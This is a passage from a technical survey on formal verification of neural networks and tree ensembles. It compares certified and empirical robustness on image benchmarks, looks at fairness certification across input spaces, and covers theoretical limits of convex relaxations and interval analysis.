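| **CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255** | | | | |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images | unknown |
| Interval | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95 |
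| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | | | |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 of 10 images | unknown |
| Interval | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
| SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 0.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
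| CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| **TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255** | | | | |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images | unknown |
| Interval | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% | 0.02 |
| SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% | 0.76 |
| AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |
| CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |

With ordinary training, the same seven-layer design has a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate certifiable network in the table is almost ten points less accurate than this at ε = 2/255 and 36 points less accurate at ε = 8/255. The difference on MNIST is less than one point at ε = 0.3, where MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 98.74% and a certified fraction of 93.90%, while ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 99.50%.

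A single row also shows only one trade-off between clean accuracy and the certified fraction. Changing α or τ moves a method along a curve of such trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues searched for these curves by trying 300 settings per method and found that many older results were poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved from 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified in CTBENCH to 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified, a higher certified fraction than any in the table.

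At ε = 8/255, tuning made little difference to the certified fraction. Plain interval training reached 35.35%, about the same as the newer methods. This may be a limit of ReLU networks trained in this way, because SortNet, a different architecture that limits how fast the scores can change, reached a certified fraction of 40.39% with 54.84% clean accuracy.

Many of these figures are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test set, which they describe as common practice. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search on a separate validation set, the results at ε = 2/255 were worse along the whole curve for every method. The certificates for the test images remain valid.

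### More robust or easier to check?

A rise in the certified fraction can come from either source, and the attack results help distinguish them. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP's network is certainly more robust on the test set than the interval-trained one, because it is robust on at least 64.41% of the images and the interval-trained network on at most 56.10%. MTL-IBP's gap is still 30 times as large, so a smaller gap does not show that a network is more robust.

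Now compare De Palma's CC-Dist network with its own teacher at the same ε:

| | Clean | Not refuted by attacks | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CC-Dist network | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The certified fraction rose by 63 points while the share of images that withstood the attacks fell by 2.6, so most of the increase probably comes from the CC-Dist network being easier to check. The network could also be more robust than its teacher, but only if the attacks missed a counterexample on many of the teacher's images, which is less likely. Proving that most of the increase comes from easier checking would take a verifier that could certify far more of the teacher's images.

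Certified fractions also don't always show which of two certifiably trained networks is more robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teacher and mostly the same settings. It reports a certified fraction of 65.20% and a fraction under attack of 68.38% for AD-CERT, against 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-Dist. Each network's true fraction lies between its two figures, so either network could be more robust. AD-CERT's 5.4-point lead in certified fraction reflects what α,β-CROWN could prove within its time limit. The lead also depends on the teacher and the tuning, since CC-Dist reaches 64.43% in De Palma's own tests.

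The "0 of 10 images" entries in the large table also need careful interpretation. CTBENCH gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, certified none, and reported the result as approximately 0%. De Palma checked 500 TinyImageNet images on a similar adversarially trained network and certified 17.4% of them. At that rate, a random sample of ten images would contain no certifiable ones about 15% of the time.

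## How large is the gap when the fraction is a share of the whole input space?

The certified fractions in the last two sections are shares of the test inputs. When a property should hold for every possible input, for example that a lending model treats men and women alike, the certified share of the input space is more useful. But this measure loses precision in another way, because the verifier certifies whole boxes of inputs and cannot certify a box that contains even one counterexample.

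### Splitting boxes and adding up volumes

Most tools start with the whole input space as one box. If they can't prove the property on a box, they split it and try again on each piece, until time runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size. Whatever is left is undecided.

On the toy network's input square, the verifier certified label A on the upper two of four squares, or 50% of the area. If it splits each remaining square into four, it can again certify the upper pieces but not those along the bottom edge. When the bottom squares have side h, the certified fraction is 1 − h. After seven rounds of splitting and 509 checks, the fraction is 99.2%.

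Two losses can keep the total below the true fraction. First, the bound inside a box may be too loose. For example, interval bounds certify that max(x, y) is below 1.1 on 50% of the unit square with four boxes and on 90% with 100 boxes, but they need 121 boxes to certify the whole square. Using more boxes can remove this loss completely here because the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere.

The second loss remains even if the verifier checks every box exactly. Each of the toy network's bottom squares contains part of the edge where the two labels tie, so the property fails somewhere in the square. The tie has no area, but it prevents the verifier from certifying any of the square's h² of area. Exact checks would therefore also certify only 1 − h.

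### The cost of smaller boxes

Suppose there are d features, each between 0 and 1, and the property holds on one side of a surface and fails on the other. If the surface has area A and the boxes have side h, the number of boxes that touch it is roughly

A / h^(d−1),

up to a factor that depends on how the surface is tilted. Each box has volume hᵈ, so together they hold a volume of about A·h. This is the share of the space that an exact check can't resolve, and part of it belongs to the side where the property holds.

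To make this shortfall ten times smaller, the verifier must use boxes with sides a tenth as long, and 10^(d−1) times as many of them along the surface. With A = 1 and a target shortfall of 1%, it has to check about 100 boxes for two features, ten billion for six, and 10²⁴ for thirteen.

Loose bounds make the unresolved strip thicker. If the bound on a box of side h is too low by at most C·h, and the margin grows in proportion to the distance from the surface, the verifier certifies every box farther from the surface than some fixed multiple of h. The shortfall is still proportional to h, but the multiple can be very large for a deep network because interval errors grow from layer to layer.

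Faster software reduces the shortfall only modestly. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that generates code specialised to one network, so it doesn't repeat the same preparation for every subregion. Within the same time limit, it proved more properties of a quadrotor drone controller than a general-purpose tool did. But by the estimate above, checking ten times as many boxes reduces the shortfall by a factor of only 1.6 with six features and 1.2 with thirteen.

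The estimate assumes that the surface slants or bends in every feature. In the toy network, the tie depends only on x₂, so a verifier that splits only x₂ can halve the shortfall by checking two more boxes. Choosing the right feature to split can therefore matter more than the verifier's speed.

Another option is to split on ReLUs, as α,β-CROWN does. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses this approach to bound probabilities. But the resulting pieces have slanted sides, so their volumes are harder to compute than those of boxes.

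### Fairness of neural networks

FairQuant, a fairness tool by Kim and colleagues, bounds the network's output on a box separately for each value of the protected attribute. It certifies the box if all the outputs have the same sign, so that everyone in the box gets the same label.

This condition is stricter than fairness. A network that ignored gender would be fair everywhere, but the tool still couldn't certify a box containing both accepted and rejected applicants, so some volume around the decision surface would remain undecided.

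The tool chooses which feature to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the output and multiplying this by the feature's range in the box. It halves a box at most 20 times, so the smallest boxes hold about a millionth of the space. Once a box has been halved 15 times, the tool also tries up to ten random inputs in it. If any of them is treated unfairly, the tool stops splitting the box and leaves all of it undecided.

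The table shows the results for 32 networks, each of which took at most about eight minutes.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Features | Networks | Certified fair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 8 | 83.7–96.4% | 3.6–16.3% |
| German credit, age | 20 | 5 | 32.7–99.8% | 0.2–67.3% |
| Adult income, gender | 13 | 12 | 19.1–91.1% | 8.9–80.9% |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, race | 6 | 7 | 97.3–98.2% | 0% |

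On COMPAS, the tool proved that the rest of the space was unfair, even for a network with 10,000 neurons, so there is no gap. The small number of features probably helped more than any property of the networks.

On the other three datasets, the tool proved no box unfair, so the upper bound on the fair fraction is still 100%. For one Adult network, it certified 19.1% of the space and found 71,012 counterexamples. These barely change the upper bound because each is a single point among trillions. In a test set, each counterexample would determine the result for one input and lower the bound.

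Random sampling would narrow this range quickly. Checking whether a randomly chosen person is treated fairly takes two runs of the network, and 10,000 such checks estimate the fair fraction with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The estimate is statistical and doesn't identify the regions where the network is fair, but it helps show how much of the undecided volume is a real gap.

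A verifier can leave a large gap even with exact checks, as happened on one of the German credit networks. Fairify, an earlier tool, divided the space into 201 boxes and ran an exact solver on each. It proved 6 boxes fair, found an unfair pair in each of 194, and left 1 unresolved, so it certified 3.0% of the space. Kim and colleagues' tool certified 58.4% of the same space with looser bounds but much smaller boxes. Fairify's gap was therefore at least 55 percentage points, and the unresolved box could account for at most half a point of that.

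### Measuring the fair part of a box

Libra, a tool by Urban and colleagues, can certify part of a box even if the box contains a counterexample. It first splits the space until each box either gets a single label or has at most U unstable ReLUs, where the user sets U. For each box without a single label, it works backwards from the labels through every on/off combination of the unstable ReLUs. This shows exactly which inputs get which label, so Libra can separate the fair part of the box from the biased part.

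In the credit-approval example, one box covers requested amounts from 0.5 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis finds age bias only from 0.54 upwards, so it counts the part from 0.5 to 0.54, which is 4% of the space, as fair. A method that required the whole box to be fair would not have counted that part.

The remaining losses come mainly from boxes that Libra excludes from the analysis because they still have too many unstable ReLUs at the smallest size the user allows. The next table shows how much of the space Libra completed for a credit-screening network with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, with U = 4. "Completed" means that it determined which inputs were fair and which were biased. The gap is at most the excluded share, apart from a small error because Libra measures each biased region by the box around it.

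| Shortest side allowed | Completed with intervals | Time | Completed with linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15.3% | 8 seconds | 69.8% | 3 minutes |
| 1/4 | 59.1% | 55 minutes | 98.3% | 14 minutes |
| 1/8 | 97.1% | 3.6 hours | 99.99% | 19 minutes |
| No limit | 100% | 6.2 hours | 100% | 17 minutes |

Tighter bounds in the first stage saved time overall because they required fewer boxes. With no limit on the side, intervals required 19,299 boxes and linear bounds required 766.

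On census data with 23 inputs, the best of three kinds of bounds completed 99.9% of the input space for a network with 20 hidden neurons, but only 61.4% for one with 80 and 24.3% for one with 320. With 1,280 neurons, none of the three finished the first stage within 13 hours. But when Urban and colleagues asked only about a group of people that made up 1% of the space, the tool completed 98.7% of that part for the largest network. They conclude that the size of the region matters more than the size of the network.

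### Exact fractions for tree ensembles

Tree ensembles allow a different approach because every combination of overlapping leaves gives a box on which the score is constant, as in Chen and colleagues' merging method. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) introduces BoxQTE, a tool that compares these boxes in pairs.

Suppose the ensemble approves a box of people in one racial group with incomes from 300 to 600, and rejects an otherwise identical box of people in another group with incomes from 500 to 700. Someone in the first box with an income between 500 and 600 would be rejected if their race alone were different. A third of the first box is therefore unfair, and the other two thirds are fair unless another rejecting box overlaps them.

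The tool can also allow a tolerance, so that the other features may differ slightly. If incomes may differ by up to 50, the tool widens the rejecting box's income range to 450 to 750, and half of the approving box becomes unfair. In both cases, the unfair part is a box, so the tool can compute its volume.

A logic solver finds the pairs of boxes that conflict. Once the tool has examined every box, the fraction is exact. Until then, the fair volume found so far gives a lower bound, and the unfair volume gives an upper bound. The tool examines the largest boxes first so that the bounds approach each other quickly.

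Zhao and colleagues tested it on boosted ensembles of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 3. They compared it with three versions of the usual splitting procedure, which uses a solver to check whether a box contains any counterexample and splits the box if it does. One version halves the range of a random feature, another splits at a threshold from a random tree node, and the third splits at thresholds until none are left and then switches to halving. Every method had 600 seconds per setting. In ten settings they measured fairness without a tolerance, and in fifteen they measured fairness or robustness with a tolerance of a tenth of each numerical feature's range.

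| Method | Finished, of 25 | Average width, all settings | Without tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 25 | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Halving | 5 | 39 points | 17 | 54 |
| Thresholds | 9 | 35 points | 0.5 | 58 |
| Thresholds, then halving | 6 | 35 points | 1 | 58 |

The width is the upper bound minus the lower bound, or zero if the method finished. BoxQTE took 131 seconds on average and 557 at most.

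The income example suggests why splitting at thresholds worked so well without a tolerance and so badly with one. Without a tolerance, every edge of an unfair region is a threshold in some tree, so the splits can follow the region exactly. With a tolerance of 50, the edge moves from 500 to 450, where there may be no threshold.

The widths in the table are larger than the actual gaps, because the splitting methods produce only lower bounds and their upper bound appears to be 100%. The results for the bank data with age as the protected attribute support this. The exact fair fraction is 91.83%, which leaves 8.17% unfair, and the third splitting method reports a width of 8 points. Its certified fraction was therefore within about 0.3 points of the exact value.

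On the same data, halving gives a width of 64 points. Its certified fraction is 36%, so its gap is about 56 points. The next table lists widths corrected in the same way for three settings without a tolerance.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Exact fair fraction | Certified by halving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, age | 99.6% | 61% | 39 points |
| Bank marketing, age | 91.8% | 36% | 56 points |
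| German credit, gender | 97.8% | 48% | 50 points |

All these gaps arose even though the solver checked each box exactly. They come from boxes that contained a counterexample and from boxes the method had no time to split further.

We can't make this correction for the settings with a tolerance, because it requires the exact fractions, and Zhao and colleagues list those only for the settings without a tolerance. Some of the large widths may be mostly real unfairness or instability. On COMPAS, for instance, all three splitting methods ended with widths between 18 and 21 points, possibly because each had nearly reached the true fraction.

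Comparing boxes will be slower for much larger ensembles because they can have exponentially more boxes. Zhao and colleagues chose small ensembles because larger ones were not significantly more accurate on these datasets.

### Uniform volume and real inputs

Much of the input space can consist of feature combinations that no real person has. The input space of one of Kim and colleagues' German credit networks contains more than 435 trillion possible applicants, while the dataset contains 1,000 people. Certifying 58% of the possible applicants could cover nearly all of the real ones or hardly any.

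A small share of the input space can also matter a lot to the people whose data fall in it. In Urban and colleagues' tests on German credit data, the median bias for requests of up to €1,000 was 0.19% of the input space. Such requests occupy only 4% of the space, so the bias affected about 4.75% of that part.

Counting boxes instead of measuring their volume also changes the fraction. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the space at every threshold in the ensemble and estimates how many of the resulting cells are sensitive to a protected feature, within a stated error and confidence. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and has thresholds at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the two middle cells are half of all the cells but only 2% of the range.

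To get a figure for real inputs, we can weight each certified box by the probability that an input falls in it. In Urban and colleagues' credit example, the fair part holds 54% of requests, the biased part 21% and the excluded part 25% if requests are spread evenly. If the shares were instead 80%, 15% and 5%, the true fair fraction would be between 80% and 85%. If they were 20%, 30% and 50%, it would be between 20% and 70%, with the same network and proofs.

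Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use the probability of each box both to compute the bounds and to guide the search, splitting the most probable undecided boxes first. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes where the property holds everywhere, and the upper bound is 100% minus the total probability of the boxes where it fails everywhere. They prove that both bounds converge to the true probability, provided that inputs exactly on the decision surface have total probability zero and the bounds computed inside each box become exact as the box shrinks.

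The tool must be able to compute the probability of a box directly from the distribution. It can do this if the features are independent or follow one of many models of dependence. In one benchmark, the task is to check whether a network predicts a high income for women nearly as often as for men, using census data with one to eight features. The tool solved seven of the eight instances within an hour each, without a GPU.

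Weighting the inputs by probability also changes the gap near the decision surface, which becomes roughly the volume of the undecided strip times the probability density there. If few real inputs lie close to the surface, the gap is small even with fairly large boxes, but if many do, it can exceed the strip's share of the total volume. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the weighted total may not be a lower bound for the real population, even though every certified box is correct.

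## How large can the gap be in principle?

The gaps measured so far range from zero to more than 90 percentage points, and in principle a gap can reach 100. A network can be robust on every test input while a sound verifier certifies none of them. We can turn any robust network into such a case by adding a few ReLUs that never change its outputs.

### A term that is always zero

For every number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. If t is positive, the first ReLU outputs t and the second outputs 0. If t is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −t. The term

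k(ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) − t)

is therefore zero for every t and every k, so adding it to a label's score changes nothing.

A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately loses the cancellation. Suppose t runs from −1 to 1. At t = 0, the triangle relaxation lets each ReLU output anything from 0 to 0.5, so one can be 0.5 while the other is 0. The resulting bounds on the term are −k/2 and k/2. Interval arithmetic also treats the t outside the ReLUs as independent of them, which widens the bounds to −2k and 2k. If t runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the triangle relaxation's bounds are ±k·u|l|/(u + |l|), where u|l|/(u + |l|) is the height of the triangle.

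In the toy network with ε = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.6. If we add the term, with t = x₁ − 0.5 and k = 20, to label B's score, the triangle relaxation allows the term to reach 20 × 0.05 = 1. The relaxation's lower bound on the margin drops to −0.425, so it can no longer certify the input.

Adding a few more copies can make every certificate fail. Suppose x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. We add eleven copies with t = x₁ − c, where c is 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Every test point then has a copy whose kink (where t = 0) is at least 0.05 from both ends of the point's region, so the triangle there is at least 0.0375 high. If no margin in the original network exceeds 10, k = 300 is enough to push every lower bound below zero. If the original network was robust on all its test inputs, the new one is too, but its certified fraction is 0%.

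The same construction works for tree ensembles. Let one stump return +k if x₁ is at most c and −k otherwise, and let a second return the opposite. Their outputs always sum to 0, but the sum of their worst leaves is −2k whenever c lies inside the region.

As with ReluSplitter's rewritten networks, the certified fraction depends on how a model computes its function as well as on the function itself.

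A complete verifier would still give the right answers, but it might take longer. Splitting the region at t = 0 makes both ReLUs linear and the term exactly zero. With the eleven copies above, only two or three kinks fall inside any region, so the extra work is small. But if we put one copy on each of 30 features, with k large enough that any unsplit copy makes the bound negative, plain branch-and-bound has to split on all 30, which creates about a billion subproblems.

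### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A multi-neuron relaxation can bound this term by exactly zero. All the actual combinations of t, ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) satisfy the linear equation ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so every point in the smallest convex set containing them does too.

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) study the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which encloses all the inputs and outputs of a layer jointly in the smallest possible convex set. They prove that for every input region with more than one point and every number T, there is a ReLU network on which even this relaxation is off by at least T.

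Their construction needs only one input, x, between −1 and 1. The first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), so it traces a bent line. The smallest convex set around this line is a triangle, which also contains the point (1, 0.5). The remaining layers compute

2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|.

This is at least T everywhere on the bent line, but it is 0 at (1, 0.5). The relaxation can't exclude that point, because constraints on later layers never remove points from an earlier one. So its lower bound is at most 0, although the true minimum is T.

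Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Suppose it can handle any consecutive 90% of the layers. We can separate the two halves of the construction with layers that only copy their inputs, adding enough that no group of that size includes layers from both halves. If affine steps and ReLU steps count as separate layers, 55 copying layers are enough, for a total of 60. Mao and colleagues prove the general result for every share below 100% and extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

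For ReLU networks, the ratio of the computed range's width to the true range's width can also be arbitrarily large, so the error isn't just a matter of scale.

These relaxations do have an advantage over treating ReLUs separately. Every ReLU network has an equivalent version on which the strongest one-layer relaxation is exact for a given region. To build it, Mao and colleagues find the true minimum m and maximum n of the output y on the region and append

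m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This clips y to the range from m to n, which leaves it unchanged on the region. The relaxation bounds the difference between the two ReLUs between 0 and n − m. But the construction uses m and n, which a verifier is supposed to find. Clipping at a guessed minimum could change the network's outputs, in which case a proof about the clipped network would not apply to the original.

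A less circular benefit is that branch-and-bound may need fewer cases. The relaxation is exact without any splitting for a network that computes the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing them one after another. For the same network, a procedure that relaxes ReLUs separately and stops only when all of them are stable needs 2^(d−1) subproblems, which is 524,288 for d = 20.

### A limit on every fast verifier

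Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) show in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that a fast verifier is unlikely to avoid large errors, even if it doesn't use convex relaxations. They consider the problem of finding, to within δ, the lowest and highest output of a network whose m inputs and single output all lie between 0 and 1.

The task is trivial for δ = 0.5, since answering 0.5 for both ends of the range is always close enough. For every smaller δ it is NP-hard and also coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate the range of every network to within 0.49.

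The proof again turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, but it also widely separates the two possible answers. The network's highest output exceeds 0.5 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula and is at most 0.5 − δ otherwise. Estimating that output to within δ is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

The first layer turns inputs of at least 0.7 into about 0.5 and inputs of at most 0.6 into a small negative number. For "not x", the network uses 1 − x instead of x. Since x and 1 − x can't both exceed 0.6, no input can make both "x" and "not x" count as true. With n clauses, each satisfied clause contributes between 1/(2n) and 1/n to a total, and each failed clause contributes −1 or less. The total is at least 0.5 if every clause holds and negative if any clause fails. The last activation stretches this difference across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

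Suppose a sound, polynomial-time verifier could prove that a network's output stays below 0.5 on a region whenever the output never exceeds 0.01 there. It would certify every network built from an unsatisfiable formula and, because it is sound, none built from a satisfiable one, so it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, every sound, polynomial-time verifier therefore fails to certify some regions where the output never exceeds 0.01, far below the 0.5 at which the label changes.

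These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how often similar cases appear in trained networks. It does rule out a fast preprocessing step that finds and removes every disguised cancellation.

### Functions that no network makes exact

The networks so far were chosen to be hard for the verifier. We could instead choose a network to suit the verifier, but for some functions even the best choice leaves some over-approximation error.

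Mirman and colleagues prove this for intervals with three points: −2 and 2 with a negative label, and 0 with a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. Many ReLU networks are, but for each of them there is some radius below 1 at which interval analysis can't certify robustness.

A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output is continuous and the label changes there. Mirman and colleagues go through the operations a ReLU network can contain and show that if two inputs give the same output, the interval bounds for some smaller region strictly between them include that output. Here, the interval bounds include 0 for some region [a, b] with a above −1 and b below 1. Some radius below 1 around the middle point therefore has no certificate.

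The uncertified part can be very small, however. Consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU((x − 1)/η + 1) − ReLU((−x − 1)/η + 1),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. For η = 1 this is 1 − |x|. On the region from −r to r, intervals let both ReLUs take their largest values at once, although x can't be at both ends. They can prove that f is positive only for r below 1 − η/2. With η = 1, this means radii below 0.5, while η = 0.01 raises the limit to 0.995. The theorem says that no choice of η, or of any other ReLU network, reaches 1. The improvement requires weights of 100 instead of 1.

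The limit is more severe for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, intervals cannot certify any one-hidden-layer network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 9 or more points at radius 0.5, and 25 or more at radius 0.1. Yet a one-hidden-layer network can be robust on any number of these points at every radius below 1.

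This happens because the output must turn around at each change of label, and the ReLUs that produce earlier turns can stay active further along. Their slopes largely cancel in the true output, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values. With enough turns, the computed range around some point includes zero.

Baader and colleagues extended the question to tighter relaxations in their 2023 paper. They asked which continuous piecewise linear functions can be expressed as a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box. The table gives their answers for functions of one input.

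| Relaxation | Every function that only rises or only falls | Every convex function | Every piecewise linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds (λ always 0 or always 1) | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | left open |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the difference between the first two rows. On [−1, 1], intervals give an upper bound of 2. The upper lines of the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to an upper bound of 1, the true maximum.

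The triangle relaxation also allows a much wider choice of networks than linear bounds do. A one-layer network for a convex function has a ReLU at each kink, and each ReLU can face left or right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for every combination of directions, so a function with 20 kinks has about a million suitable networks, whereas keeping λ at 0 gives exact bounds for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could produce better networks, if the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues described can be overcome.

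With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even on max(x, y), which is convex and rises with both inputs. The earlier network y + ReLU(x − y) gave a bound of 1.5 instead of 1 on the unit square. To show that every other finite network has an error on some box, Baader and colleagues zoom in on the line x = y:

1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many pieces, on each of which it is linear. So there is a small square around some point of the line in which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on the line.
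2. Sums of ReLUs that all switch on the same line can be replaced by a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y). The triangle relaxation is at least as precise on the replacement.
3. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear function plus α·ReLU(x − y), for some number α.
4. The only function of this form that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), and its bound is too high.

If the small square has side s, the error in the last step is s/2. A network with many pieces could have a tiny s, so the proof guarantees some error but not a large one.

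### Networks that intervals can certify

Even interval bounds can be nearly exact if the network is suitably chosen. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

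The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where it is well below. The network adds up "bumps", functions that equal 1 on one box of a fine grid and fall quickly to 0 outside it. Interval arithmetic may overcount where bumps overlap, but the network removes the excess by clipping the total at 1. On any box, only two slices near the minimum of f and two near its maximum can then cause an error. Two slices have a total height of δ, so each bound is off by at most δ.

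For f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], for example, they use five slices, each 0.8 high. On [−1, 1], f ranges from −2 to 2, and the interval bounds on the network are −2 and 1.2. The upper bound is below the maximum of f, but it is still sound because the network only approximates f and its own outputs stay within the bounds.

Wang and colleagues generalise the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and apply it to classifiers with two labels. If a continuous classifier is robust on a finite test set and its output never equals the threshold between the labels in any test region, we can choose δ smaller than the output's shortest distance from the threshold. The resulting network gives every test point the same label as the original classifier does, and interval analysis certifies that it is robust at all of them.

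Together with the cancelling term, this means that networks computing the same or nearly the same function can have very different certified fractions. For any such classifier that is itself a ReLU network, there is another network that computes exactly the same function but on which the triangle relaxation certifies nothing. Interval bounds can certify everything on a third network that closely approximates the classifier.

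The positive theorems are consistent with the impossibility results, which rule out zero error on every box but don't rule out a small error. In the three-point example, the error matters only at radii very close to 1. The positive theorems don't help someone who has to verify a particular network, because they are about another network that computes nearly the same function.

That other network may be far too large to build. If f changes by at most as much as the feature that changes most, and δ is 0.1, the grid needs 20 cells per feature. That is 400 cells for two features and about 10¹⁰²⁰ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of ReLUs per bump from 10m − 3 to 4m + 2 for m inputs, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with m.

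A better construction might give a smaller network, but probably no fast procedure can find one for every function. If a fast procedure could convert any given network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, we could compute those bounds to approximate the original's range. Wang and colleagues' hardness theorem rules this out unless P = NP. Finding good networks for particular tasks may still be possible, and certified training attempts this. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find a network as accurate and as easy to certify as their theorem shows is possible, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

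### Completeness in abstract interpretation

Researchers in program analysis have a general theory of when an over-approximation loses nothing. They call this property completeness, and it concerns a chosen family of shapes and an operation, not a verifier's ability to decide every case. Write ρ(X) for the smallest set of the chosen shape that contains X, such as the smallest box. The survey *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of completeness for an operation f:

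- backward: ρ(f(ρ(X))) = ρ(f(X)), so enclosing the inputs first makes the final enclosure no larger
- forward: ρ(f(ρ(X))) = f(ρ(X)), so applying f to a set of the chosen shape gives another set of that shape.

Boxes are complete for ReLUs in both senses, since applying a ReLU to each coordinate of a box gives another box. They are complete in neither sense for the layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which turns a square into a diamond. Convex sets are complete in both senses for affine layers, which keep them convex, but in neither sense for ReLU layers, which can bend a straight line, as in Mao and colleagues' construction.

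If every operation in a network is backward complete, the whole network is too, and the final bounds are exact. This almost never happens. In *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues write that only straightforward abstractions are complete for all programs and inputs. They study a weaker condition, local completeness, which requires precision only on particular inputs.

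Local completeness is more relevant for a test set, because only the regions around the test points matter. For example, Mao and colleagues' strongest one-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on a region if every layer of the network turns it into another convex set. Certification doesn't require exact bounds, because a loose lower bound on the margin is enough if it is positive.

An incomplete verifier's success can depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) points out that giving an analyser more precise information about a program's inputs can make a proof fail. Linear bounds with the usual rule for choosing λ behave this way. For example, ReLU(v) − v + 0.5 has a true minimum of 0.5 on both [−1, 1.1] and [−1, 0.9]. On the first interval, the rule gives λ = 1 and the lower bound is exactly 0.5. On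 the second, it gives λ = 0 and the bound is −0.4, so the verifier certifies the larger region but not the smaller one inside it. Interval bounds, by contrast, never get worse when the region shrinks.

### Bounding the imprecision

*Partial (In)Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* (Campion, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi, 2022) relaxes completeness so that an analysis may have a limited error. Its framework works with most of the usual distance measures between abstract values and includes a proof system for deriving an upper bound on the error that builds up during an analysis. *A Logic for the Imprecision of Abstract Interpretations* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2026) develops another logic that carries error bounds through a program.

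For a classifier, the natural error to limit is how far the verifier's lower bound on the margin falls below the true minimum margin, since this error and the margins together determine the gap. The cancelling term shows that no single limit on this error holds for all networks, so a useful limit has to be derived from the particular network.

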